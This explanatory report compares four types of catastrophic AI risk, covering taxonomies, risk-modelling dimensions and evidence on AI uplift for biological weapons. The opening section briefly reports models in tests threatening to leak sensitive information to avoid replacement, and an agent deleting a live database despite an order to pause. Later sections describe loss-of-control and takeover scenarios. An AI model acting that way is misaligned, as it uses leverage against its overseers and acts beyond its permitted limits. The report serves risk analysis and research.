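# Types of catastrophic AI risk: how they differ in mechanism, severity and warning signs

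## What counts as a catastrophe, and the four types compared here

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause harm on a very large scale or help people cause it. Researchers, governments and AI companies use the phrase for four outcomes in particular: biological weapons made with AI help, large cyberattacks in which AI does much of the work, AI systems that escape human control, and small groups using AI to gain power that nobody else can check. Apart from their scale and the involvement of AI, these outcomes have little in common. For example, an epidemic can kill within weeks, while a regime that no longer needs its people's cooperation might last for generations without killing anyone.

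The warning signs of an AI catastrophe depend on the type of catastrophe. For example, a test of how well an AI model handles virology questions is relevant to the danger of biological weapons, but it is nearly useless for judging whether a government could run its police without human officers.

### The basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. An unlikely pandemic can therefore be a greater risk than a near-certain theft of a few dollars.

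A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, though the threshold is a matter of convention. Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, set it at roughly a tenth of the world's population affected and give the 1918 influenza pandemic as an example. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Grey and Segerie distinguish the two by whether humanity can recover. A catastrophe can therefore be existential even if people survive it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, include a permanent dystopian society in this category.

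A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and what could stop it. In a small-scale example, criminals use an AI system to find a flaw in a hospital's software, lock the patient records and demand a ransom. They fail if the hospital has already repaired the flaw or kept copies of the records elsewhere.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in late 2026. Because the models that qualify change as the technology advances, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines the term by capability rather than a fixed amount of computing power. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, with tools and little supervision. The same publication describes an agent on an online coding platform that deleted a company's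 live database in July 2025, although the user had asked it to pause changes.

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Since April 2025, the FBI has recorded campaigns in which fraudsters use AI to imitate the voices of senior American officials. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. In tests that Anthropic set in fictional companies, some models threatened to disclose sensitive information to avoid being replaced, though nobody had asked them to. The two types differ in whether the person or the system has the harmful aim. Harm can also result from error, without any harmful aim, as may have happened with the deleted database.

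### The four types

A biological weapon is a germ or toxin that someone releases on purpose to cause disease or death. The worry is that an AI system could give attackers help they could not get as easily, or at all, from books, search engines or colleagues. The system supplies knowledge or designs, and its role ends before anyone falls ill. If the germ is contagious, it then spreads from person to person without further work by the attackers.

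In a cyberattack, someone breaks into a computer system or disrupts it to steal, spy, extort or destroy. AI can advise the attacker here too, but it can also carry out much of the attack, because finding and exploiting software flaws are both done on a computer. The attack harms people through whatever the computers run, such as electricity, hospitals or payments. Most cyberattacks are far from catastrophic. To cause a catastrophe, an attacker would need to hit a target that very many people depend on, or a great many targets at once.

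Loss of control means that AI systems come to act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. This can happen without anyone intending harm. The usual explanation is misalignment, but a misaligned system that its operators can still correct or switch off does not yet count as a loss of control. Accounts of how a loss of control would end vary widely, and the worst end in human extinction.

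In power concentration, a government, a company or a faction inside one of them uses AI to gain power that courts, voters, rivals and its own staff can no longer check. The AI systems do what their owners tell them, and the danger comes from who the owners are. AI that does the work of soldiers and officials is especially important to this risk because the people it replaces could have refused an order.

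### Four groupings side by side

Dividing AI risks by outcome, as this report does, is one option among several. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit cleanly into a single category. Four influential lists use different criteria to sort the risks.

In an influential 2023 overview, Hendrycks and colleagues sorted the risks into four types by cause. *Malicious use* is harm that someone intends. *AI race* covers competition that pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems or hand decisions over to them. *Organisational risks* are accidents in the institutions that build and run AI, and *rogue AIs* are systems more intelligent than the people who try to control them. Bengio and colleagues use three headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks arise from the spread of AI through society and the resulting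 changes in how people and institutions behave.

The European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, released on 10 July 2025, lists four "specified systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful people believe and do. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers.

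In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works alone for days or weeks and runs in millions of copies. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security adviser should fear from it. His five answers are autonomy risks (the AI has aims of its own), misuse for destruction (the AI follows someone's orders to destroy), misuse for seizing power, economic disruption and indirect effects.

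| Grouping | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | AI race, as cyberwarfare | Rogue AIs, with parts under malicious use and AI race | Malicious use, through surveillance and censorship |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malicious use | Malfunctions | No section of its own |
| EU Code of Practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Outside the four specified risks |
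| Amodei | Misuse for destruction | Misuse for destruction | Autonomy risks | Misuse for seizing power |

The four lists are most consistent in how they classify biological weapons. All four treat them chiefly as a deliberate human act, though the EU heading also covers accidents and three other kinds of weapon.

Cyberattacks are harder to classify, and the choice of heading affects which remedies seem relevant. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI race in which two states automate their cyberwarfare and an accident escalates before any human can step in. Their remedies for an AI race are safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. Bengio and colleagues have in mind malicious use by criminals and state-linked hackers. Restricting access to dangerous models is a more natural remedy for that, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend it for malicious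 use. The same break-in to a power company's network could therefore lead readers to consider either treaties or customer checks, depending on the heading.

Amodei's list puts cyberattacks under the same heading as biological weapons, but his first worry also includes cyber operations as one way the imagined country might dominate the world. Risks under the same heading may also arrive at different times. In a later essay, Amodei wrote that frontier models already posed very real cyber risks, that biological risks "may soon follow", and that serious autonomy risks might not be far behind.

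The four lists define loss of control differently. Bengio and colleagues mean AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The Code sets a lower bar, requiring only that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A failure that engineers repaired the next day could meet only the Code's definition. Bengio and colleagues also define a *passive* loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that human control erodes without any system escaping. Hendrycks and colleagues cover loss of control under three headings, because a malicious person might deliberately release an uncontrolled agent and competing firms might gradually give control away.

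The sources differ most in how they classify power concentration. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as malicious use, in which someone sets out to make their rule irreversible with mass surveillance and censorship. Amodei gives it its own heading. Grey and Segerie put it among systemic risks, which they describe as threats no single actor intended. Bengio and colleagues have no section on it, although a foreword by the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw lists concentration of power among the wider impacts under review. These differences partly reflect a disagreement about intent. A small group can end up with power that no one else can check because a ruler deliberately built a surveillance state, or because the market left three companies with all the capable models, which nobody may have planned.

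The EU's Code does not include power concentration among its four specified risks, but "concentration of power" does appear in a longer set of examples that developers draw on when they list possible systemic risks. Every developer that signs the Code must treat the four specified risks as risks of its model. Whether it adds power concentration depends on its own process for identifying risks, and the developer is one of the parties that might end up with the power. The Code probably leaves power concentration out of the four because it requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and how much power a model gives its owner depends as much on who else has one as on what the model can do.

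All four lists also include items outside the four outcomes. Bengio and colleagues cover effects on jobs and on people's capacity to make their own choices. Amodei includes economic disruption, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his forecast that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Manipulation, which the EU specifies, could be a means to power, but people who never gain power could also do great damage with it. Competition and carelessness make other harms more likely but are not harms in themselves, so Grey and Segerie take them out of the main categories and call them "risk amplifiers". A list of outcomes separates a pandemic from a coup but has no place for a race between companies, which could hasten either. The list by Hendrycks and colleagues has the opposite weakness.

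Sources differ in what they mean by the same label, as well as in how they group risks. Bengio and colleagues don't count a biological weapon as a systemic risk, because it comes from malicious use, but it is one of the clearest examples under the EU's definition. The meaning of "catastrophic" varies too. The World Internet Conference's grouping of November 2026 has five areas, only one of which is called "Catastrophic and Existential Risks". That area consists mainly of loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. Cyberattacks fall under "Misuse and Criminal Risks", and no area is devoted to power concentration. The Conference's assessment that catastrophic risks so far have "limited real-world exposure" therefore doesn't cover all four types compared here. It excludes cyberattacks, for which the Conference finds strong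 evidence in the same assessment.

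## How to compare mechanisms: from the source of danger to the harm

Two risks in the same category can cause harm in quite different ways. Safety engineers compare such risks by breaking each into three parts. A hazard is a potential source of harm, an event is the occurrence that releases it, and a consequence is the harm that follows. A tank of chlorine at a waterworks is a hazard, a crack that lets the gas out is an event, and injuries to the neighbours are the consequence. Each part offers a different way to reduce the risk. The waterworks could switch to a safer chemical, inspect the tank more often or plan an evacuation.

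### Hazard, event and consequence in AI

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies the scheme to six AI risks. Two of them, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict, fall outside the four types compared here. The paper splits loss of control into sudden and gradual forms and groups biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

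| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | A model with capabilities relevant to such weapons | Someone releases the germ, chemical or other material | Mass injury and death |
| Cyber-offence | A model capable of cyberattacks | A cyberattack | Damaged infrastructure, disrupted supply chains, more international conflict |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI, far more capable than humans | The AI makes biological weapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
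| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy |

In all four rows, Chin treats what the AI can do as the hazard, a choice he admits is partly subjective. One reason for this choice is that the same capability can do good or harm. For example, a model that helps with medical research could also help someone make a weapon. Another reason is that AI companies already test their models for capabilities.

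Those tests cover only the first column. As Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out, companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for capabilities, which are only the source of risk. They calculate the risk itself as a product of three numbers:

risk = how often someone starts the chain of events × the probability that the chain runs to its end × the size of the harm

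To use invented figures, suppose criminals attempt a certain cyberattack 200 times a year, one attempt in 100 succeeds, and each success causes $5 million in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If an AI model doubles the success rate, the expected damage doubles. If the model also doubles the number of attempts by drawing in more attackers, the expected damage quadruples. A test of the model's hacking skill provides evidence about the success rate but little about how many people will attempt the attack.

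The best place to intervene in the chain from hazard to harm also varies by risk. For biological weapons, Chin puts safeguards at both ends of the chain, with developers limiting what a model can do and health authorities limiting a pandemic. For a sudden loss of control, nearly all his safeguards come before the event, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. For a gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI that is good at many tasks. Most people want such AI, so the safeguards have to come later, in how society adopts it and provides for people who lose their income.

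The event is hardest to identify in the gradual case, because AI displaces workers over years and no single day counts as the release of the hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers can argue that a system is safe, raises the similar question of whether a wrongly specified goal in an AI system becomes a hazardous event straight away or only once it has caused billions of dollars of damage.

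### Seven dimensions

Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions. *Intent* separates deliberate harm, such as arson, from accidents, such as a fire from a stove left on. *Competency* is whether the AI succeeds at something people don't want or fails at something they do want. A model that writes working malicious software is competent, and one that misreads a medical scan is incompetent. *Entity* is who acts, which can be humans, AI or a combination. A burglar who asks a chatbot about locks is a human actor, while an agent that breaks into a network by itself is an AI actor.

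*Polarity* is single-agent if the harm comes from one actor and multi-agent if it arises from several actors' responses to one another. Chin's multi-agent example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion. One large sell order set off further selling by high-speed trading algorithms. *Linearity* describes the path from cause to harm. A row of falling dominoes is a linear process. In a non-linear process, effects feed back on their causes, so a small disturbance can do disproportionate damage. For example, a minor delay can spread through a tightly run supply chain and stop factories that never dealt with the original supplier.

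*Reach* describes whether a harm falls on those who took part in the activity (internalised) or on others (externalised). A gambler's losses are internalised, while the harm a factory's smoke does to its neighbours is externalised. *Order* describes whether an effect is direct (first-order) or results from a direct effect (second-order). Mass unemployment caused by AI would be a first-order effect, and political unrest among the unemployed would be second-order.

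The table below gives the values from Chin's summary. "Variable" means that the dimension has no fixed value for that risk.

| Dimension | Weapons of mass destruction | Cyber-offence | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional | Intentional | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency | Competent | Competent | Competent | Competent (variable in his text) |
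| Entity | Humans | Variable | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | Single-agent | Single-agent | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
| Linearity | Linear | Linear | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Internalised | Internalised | Internalised | Internalised |
| Order | First-order | First-order | First-order | First-order (variable in his text) |

Classifying risks this way is useful in practice because Chin links the values to remedies. For intentional harm, he lists customer checks and stronger security around models, and for unintentional harm, accountability and the study of past failures. Linear risks suit traditional risk management, while non-linear risks call for methods that examine a whole system, including how its parts interact.

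### How well the dimensions separate the risks

Chin's text and summary table differ on the competency and order of gradual loss of control. "Variable" seems the better value for both. On competency, people could lose influence to AI that does their jobs well, or to AI whose mistakes they have stopped checking. On order, losing a job to AI is a direct effect, while losing political influence because the state no longer needs one's taxes is indirect.

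The values for reach are also odd. Chin classes all four risks in the table as internalised and reserves "externalised" for environmental and geopolitical risks, so reach does not distinguish the four. At least for weapons, the value also looks wrong. He defines harm as internalised if it falls mainly on those involved in the activity, but most victims of an epidemic would have had nothing to do with the attack.

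A bigger problem is that Chin distinguishes weapons from cyber-offence only by who acts. He leaves the actor open for cyber-offence because an AI could, in theory, conduct a cyberattack without human involvement. But he also writes that people don't typically regard cyber risks as catastrophic, and that the harm depends on the target. His historical examples also have little in common. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, reportedly damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

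The evidence available for monitoring these risks differs just as much. Murray and colleagues say that AI is already raising the risk from cyber-offence, and they cite an analysis that drew on more than 12,000 real incidents of AI-powered cyberattack. For biological weapons, the most useful data they mention is the lack of attacks in recent years, which puts an upper limit on the risk so far. Analysts can count cyberattacks to see whether they are increasing, but they have no comparable series for biological attacks.

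None of Chin's seven dimensions covers the number of victims, the speed of the harm or whether anyone can undo it. He mentions that a draft of the EU's Code of Practice included speed and irreversibility among the features of systemic risks, but he didn't adopt either as a dimension. He also assigns no probabilities or severities, so his table cannot show which risk is worst or most likely.

According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, with few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios or ranking them. Nuclear engineers moved to numerical estimates in 1975, when the American Reactor Safety Study split a reactor disaster into smaller failures and estimated the probability of each. Their method works if engineers can list most of the ways a machine might fail, which is much harder for a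 general-purpose AI system. Murray and colleagues think their step-by-step calculation can handle weapons, cyber-offence and loss of control, but they don't claim it works for diffuse risks that cascade over time, such as labour-market disruption. Linearity therefore gives some idea of which risks analysts can quantify, which makes it one of Chin's more useful dimensions.

### A missing row: power concentration

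Chin's table has no row for power concentration. He comes closest when he remarks that AI-enabled surveillance and control, by states or others, could support authoritarian regimes, which he lists among risks whose dimensions resemble those of weapons. By contrast, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes the centralisation of power as a separate risk.

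The row is harder to add than it sounds because of the disagreement about intent mentioned earlier. *New 80k problem profile*, a post about an article by the researcher Rose Hadshar, describes the same split between people who mainly fear a deliberate seizure of power and those who mainly fear economic forces. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that published the article, Hadshar discusses a scenario in which elections continue, but a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. Voters go along with this because they are getting rich.

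The values below are not Chin's. They are a new classification that applies his definitions to both processes.

| Dimension | Sudden seizure of power | Slow accumulation of power |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | Competent | Competent |
| Entity | Combination of humans and AI | Combination of humans and AI |
| Polarity | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
| Linearity | Linear | Non-linear |
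| Reach | Externalised | Externalised |
| Order | First-order | Second-order |

In a sudden seizure, one group gives the orders and its AI systems carry them out, so the loss of freedom follows directly from the group's aims. In the slow version, many companies replace workers with AI to keep up with their competitors. The owners of the most successful systems grow rich, and their wealth buys political influence, which brings favourable laws and more wealth. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a similar loop between economic and political power, one that needs no coordinated plan.

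The two columns differ on four of the seven dimensions. A sudden seizure has more in common with Chin's weapons row, differing from it only in entity and reach. His remark about surveillance therefore fits a deliberate seizure fairly well but the slow version badly. Some of the new values are debatable. For example, a company that lobbies for laws in its favour wants at least some of the power it gains, so intent in the slow version could also reasonably be "variable". The two columns would still differ on the same four dimensions.

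The exercise also shows a weakness in the remedies. Chin recommends customer checks against intentional harm, but these work only if the dangerous person is a customer. In a seizure of power, that person might run the AI company or the government that is supposed to regulate it. Chin's historical precedent for a sudden loss of control is the Chilean military coup of 1973, which he uses to show how quickly an established system can fall to a powerful group with other aims, and how hard the result is to reverse. Because the coup was a human seizure of power, it is an even closer precedent for the row he left out.

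### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

The contrast between sudden and slow also applies to risks other than power concentration. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls an existential catastrophe *decisive* if one abrupt, overwhelming event causes it. Her main example is philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI, told to make paperclips, takes over the world's resources to make more of them. In an *accumulative* catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

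Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Governments watch their citizens constantly, fabricated media have destroyed public trust, and small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier germs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments busy with crises at home cannot organise a common response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

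Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how far a shock can travel, but the world recovered from it. Grey and Segerie, citing earlier work, give a collapse without recovery an extremely low probability. Kasirzadeh's argument is stronger for less severe catastrophes, and she allows for this weaker reading. She also answers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, arguing that the complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. She leaves open which early signals would show that a society was close to collapse.

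Kasirzadeh defines decisive risk in terms of superintelligent AI, but if the term covers any single overwhelming event, all four types of catastrophe can be either decisive or accumulative. One engineered pandemic could be decisive, while a series of smaller outbreaks could wear down hospitals and public trust. A cyberattack could disable several countries at once, or years of lesser attacks could leave their infrastructure too fragile to withstand a storm. People could lose control of AI in a takeover or through thousands of separate decisions to let it run things. Power can change hands in a coup or collect slowly in a few companies. Grey and Segerie draw the same distinction within their category of systemic risks but classify power concentration only as accumulative, which leaves out coups.

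A slow process does not have to end in a crash, however. Chin's definition of gradual loss of control, borrowed from Kasirzadeh, includes a critical event that sets off the catastrophe. But the scenario he maps is gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them, and it needs no such event. His single row therefore covers both a society that breaks down and one that keeps working while its people lose influence. A monitoring system designed to detect growing instability might warn of the first but miss the second.

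*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses "accumulative" in a milder sense, for harm that builds up through repeated conversations with AI systems and need not threaten society as a whole.

Kasirzadeh recommends different oversight for her two types of risk. For decisive risks, she proposes central control of advanced AI development, similar to the international system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses across the banking system. Power concentration would make either arrangement awkward, since a central authority over advanced AI would itself hold great power.

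## Biological weapons: how AI could help an attacker, and the evidence that it does

Public risk reports describe a biological attack as a series of stages in which the attacker makes a plan, obtains or produces a germ or toxin, prepares it for use and releases it. AI could help at some of these stages. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*, Bengio and colleagues found that general-purpose AI systems can write laboratory instructions, help when an experiment goes wrong and answer technical questions. How much this adds to the real danger remains very uncertain, because producing a biological weapon also involves practical barriers.

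### From intent to release

An attempt fails if any one of its stages fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack has six stages and the attacker has a 50% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all six is only 1.6%. If AI made success certain at one stage, the overall chance would double to 3.1%. If AI raised the chance at every stage to 75%, the overall chance would be almost 18%. Real stages are not independent, and a patient attacker may be able to try again, but moderate help at every stage can still matter more than perfect help at one.

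AI companies have designed some of their tests with this in mind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which covers the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, describes making a catastrophic weapon as a process that requires considerable knowledge and skill, is prone to failure and often has many bottlenecks. Anthropic therefore focuses more on whether a model can help someone through a long series of steps than on single dangerous answers.

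Besides the safeguards that Chin puts at either end of the chain, a supplier can break it by refusing an order, or the police by acting on a tip.

If all of that fails, the harm depends heavily on whether the disease is contagious. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, could harm only those who came into contact with the letters or their contents. The FBI concluded that a scientist in the US Army's biodefence programme had sent the letters, so the case is a poor guide to what a novice with a chatbot could do.

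A contagious disease can reach far more people. If each patient infects two others, one case leads to about 1,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth. The influenza pandemic of 1918, a natural outbreak, killed between 17 million and 100 million people by most estimates. Even 17 million is more than three million times as many people as the letters killed. An attack on one city could therefore kill people on every continent, including the attacker's own supporters. Immunity, changes in behaviour and medical care all slow an epidemic, so most outbreaks end long before reaching that scale.

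The number of past victims is a weak guide to the severity of this risk, because most of the expected harm could come from a single event unlike any previous biological attack.

### Chatbots and design tools

Two kinds of AI system could help an attacker. General chatbots learn mostly from text and answer questions on almost any subject. Biological design tools learn from biological data, and scientists use them to predict how molecules will behave or to propose new ones, often in the search for medicines.

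The main worry about chatbots is that they could increase the number of people able to attempt an attack. With design tools, the bigger worry is that an expert could make something worse than anything found in nature. A novice would probably get little from such a tool, because they couldn't interpret its output or act on it.

A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can monitor conversations, block some of them and ban users, but nobody can do that for a tool that people download and run themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those are fully open source, so about one in seven of the best tools is both risky and free for anyone to copy. Of 375 tools surveyed, only 3% had any safeguards.

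General models have begun to do some of the specialised work too. Claude Mythos 5.1 came first on most of the life-science tests Anthropic and its partners ran, including tests of protein design. If one system can both explain a subject to a beginner and do an expert's design work, evidence about only one ability leaves out part of the risk.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with the other help available. A frightening answer from a chatbot provides no uplift if the user could have found it just as easily with a search engine. To measure uplift, researchers therefore need a comparison group that works without AI.

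Few developers had published such a comparison by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven companies and lists a comparison only for Anthropic. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The trial measured planning on paper and did not cover laboratory work. Legal limits also hold back research. According to ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report*, Bengio's team warned that researchers who study how AI helps with weapons, or publish their results, could inadvertently break national security laws or treaties.

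*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how access to AI affected novices' laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the laboratory work of producing a virus. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory methods. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

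The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times that of the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

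The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Biologists and experienced forecasters in a companion study also predicted much higher rates, of 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The largest effect was on a task that 68.8% of the AI group completed, against 55.3% of the internet group. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates on that task were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people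 had finished, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect.

The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was small. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the tasks, and a novice may not know enough to notice the errors. People who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers checked this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI users lost some faith in the models, while people in the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

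The trial doesn't measure how much the models of late 2026 would help. Its participants used systems that are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Newer models make fewer mistakes on some biological work, people have had more practice with them, and developers can connect them to laboratory software. The trial also didn't test trained biologists, who could catch a model's errors and ask better questions.

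In other respects the trial may make an attack look easier than it is. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate, partly simplified tasks, so participants did not have to obtain the materials or carry a project through from start to finish. Even if a participant had completed every task, that would not have shown that a novice could make a weapon.

In the trial, expertise affected how much people got out of the models, and the same was true of a far stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic had people probe it in 2026, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, and users who didn't carried the errors forward.

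### What developers did without proof

Bengio and colleagues report that major developers released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections for this reason, according to a summary in a listing of its *System card* (2025). Hong's participants used models from the Opus 4 series, among others.

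The trial by Hong's team found no significant uplift, but its confidence interval includes a large effect, so it doesn't show that these precautions are unnecessary. The developers hadn't found uplift either, but they couldn't rule it out. Whether to add safeguards then depends on how much harm each mistake could do. An unnecessary filter frustrates biologists and slows some useful research, while a missing one could contribute to an epidemic. The developers therefore had good reason to act before they had proof.

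### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic has since set two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and says it will add safeguards when a model reaches either one. The lower threshold, CB-1, covers weapons that already exist. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

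The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use it to develop such weapons without recruiting any of the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. Anthropic wrote of Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the lower threshold, and that it assumes so to be cautious. The classification is therefore weaker evidence of danger than a novice's demonstrated success would be.

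In June 2026, the system card for *Claude Fable 5* and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, concluded that the models did not cross the higher threshold, but described this conclusion as "much less clear" than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This was not enough to meet the threshold, which requires a model to replace a rare expert.

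That definition was fairly new. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's earlier wording focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. The new wording is more precise but also looks harder to satisfy, so verdicts from different times may not be comparable if they use different definitions.

Anthropic based its verdict on Mythos 5.1 largely on the model's weaknesses. The model rarely came up with original ideas, judged strategy poorly, overstated what its plans could achieve and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Biologists scored its usefulness on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). Their median score was 2, and none of them gave it a 4.

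The results of a defensive exercise were less reassuring. Five biologists with doctorates each teamed up with a specialist in using AI, and each pair used a model to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had an expert in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The experts' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the others'. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. In this exercise, AI closed most of the gap between general microbiologists and plant disease experts, although a written plan is still far from a working result.

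*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the higher threshold. Its main criticism is that Anthropic's conclusion depends on the subjective ratings of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated help with chemical weapons. The reviewers were also concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of that conclusion. They estimated that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, which may have made the model look weaker than it was.

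In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the model's system card. Some figures he quotes from the card had risen quickly. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce one set of research plans without the model, compared with 8.4 days for plans made with Opus 5.5. But no plan had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

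Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not said clearly what result would have counted as crossing the threshold. He also expects that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that now limit these models. He writes of the company's tests, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

His doubt is well founded, because a verdict that relies on a model's weaknesses holds only as long as users cannot compensate for them. A better method of checking the model's work, or more computing power for each question, could remove a weakness after testing. The danger could then rise without a new model, and a company that tests only before each release would miss it. Results have changed gradually so far, which is some evidence against an imminent jump but doesn't rule one out.

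### Warning signs

Uplift trials give the most direct warning that AI could help with a biological attack, because they measure what people can do with a model's help. But they are slow: participants in Hong's trial finished in August 2025, and by the time the results appeared in February 2026, the models they had used were no longer the newest. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. Future trials could give earlier warning if they tracked progress through each task as well as final success. In Hong's trial, the benefit of AI was more visible in the intermediate steps than in the number of people who completed the tasks.

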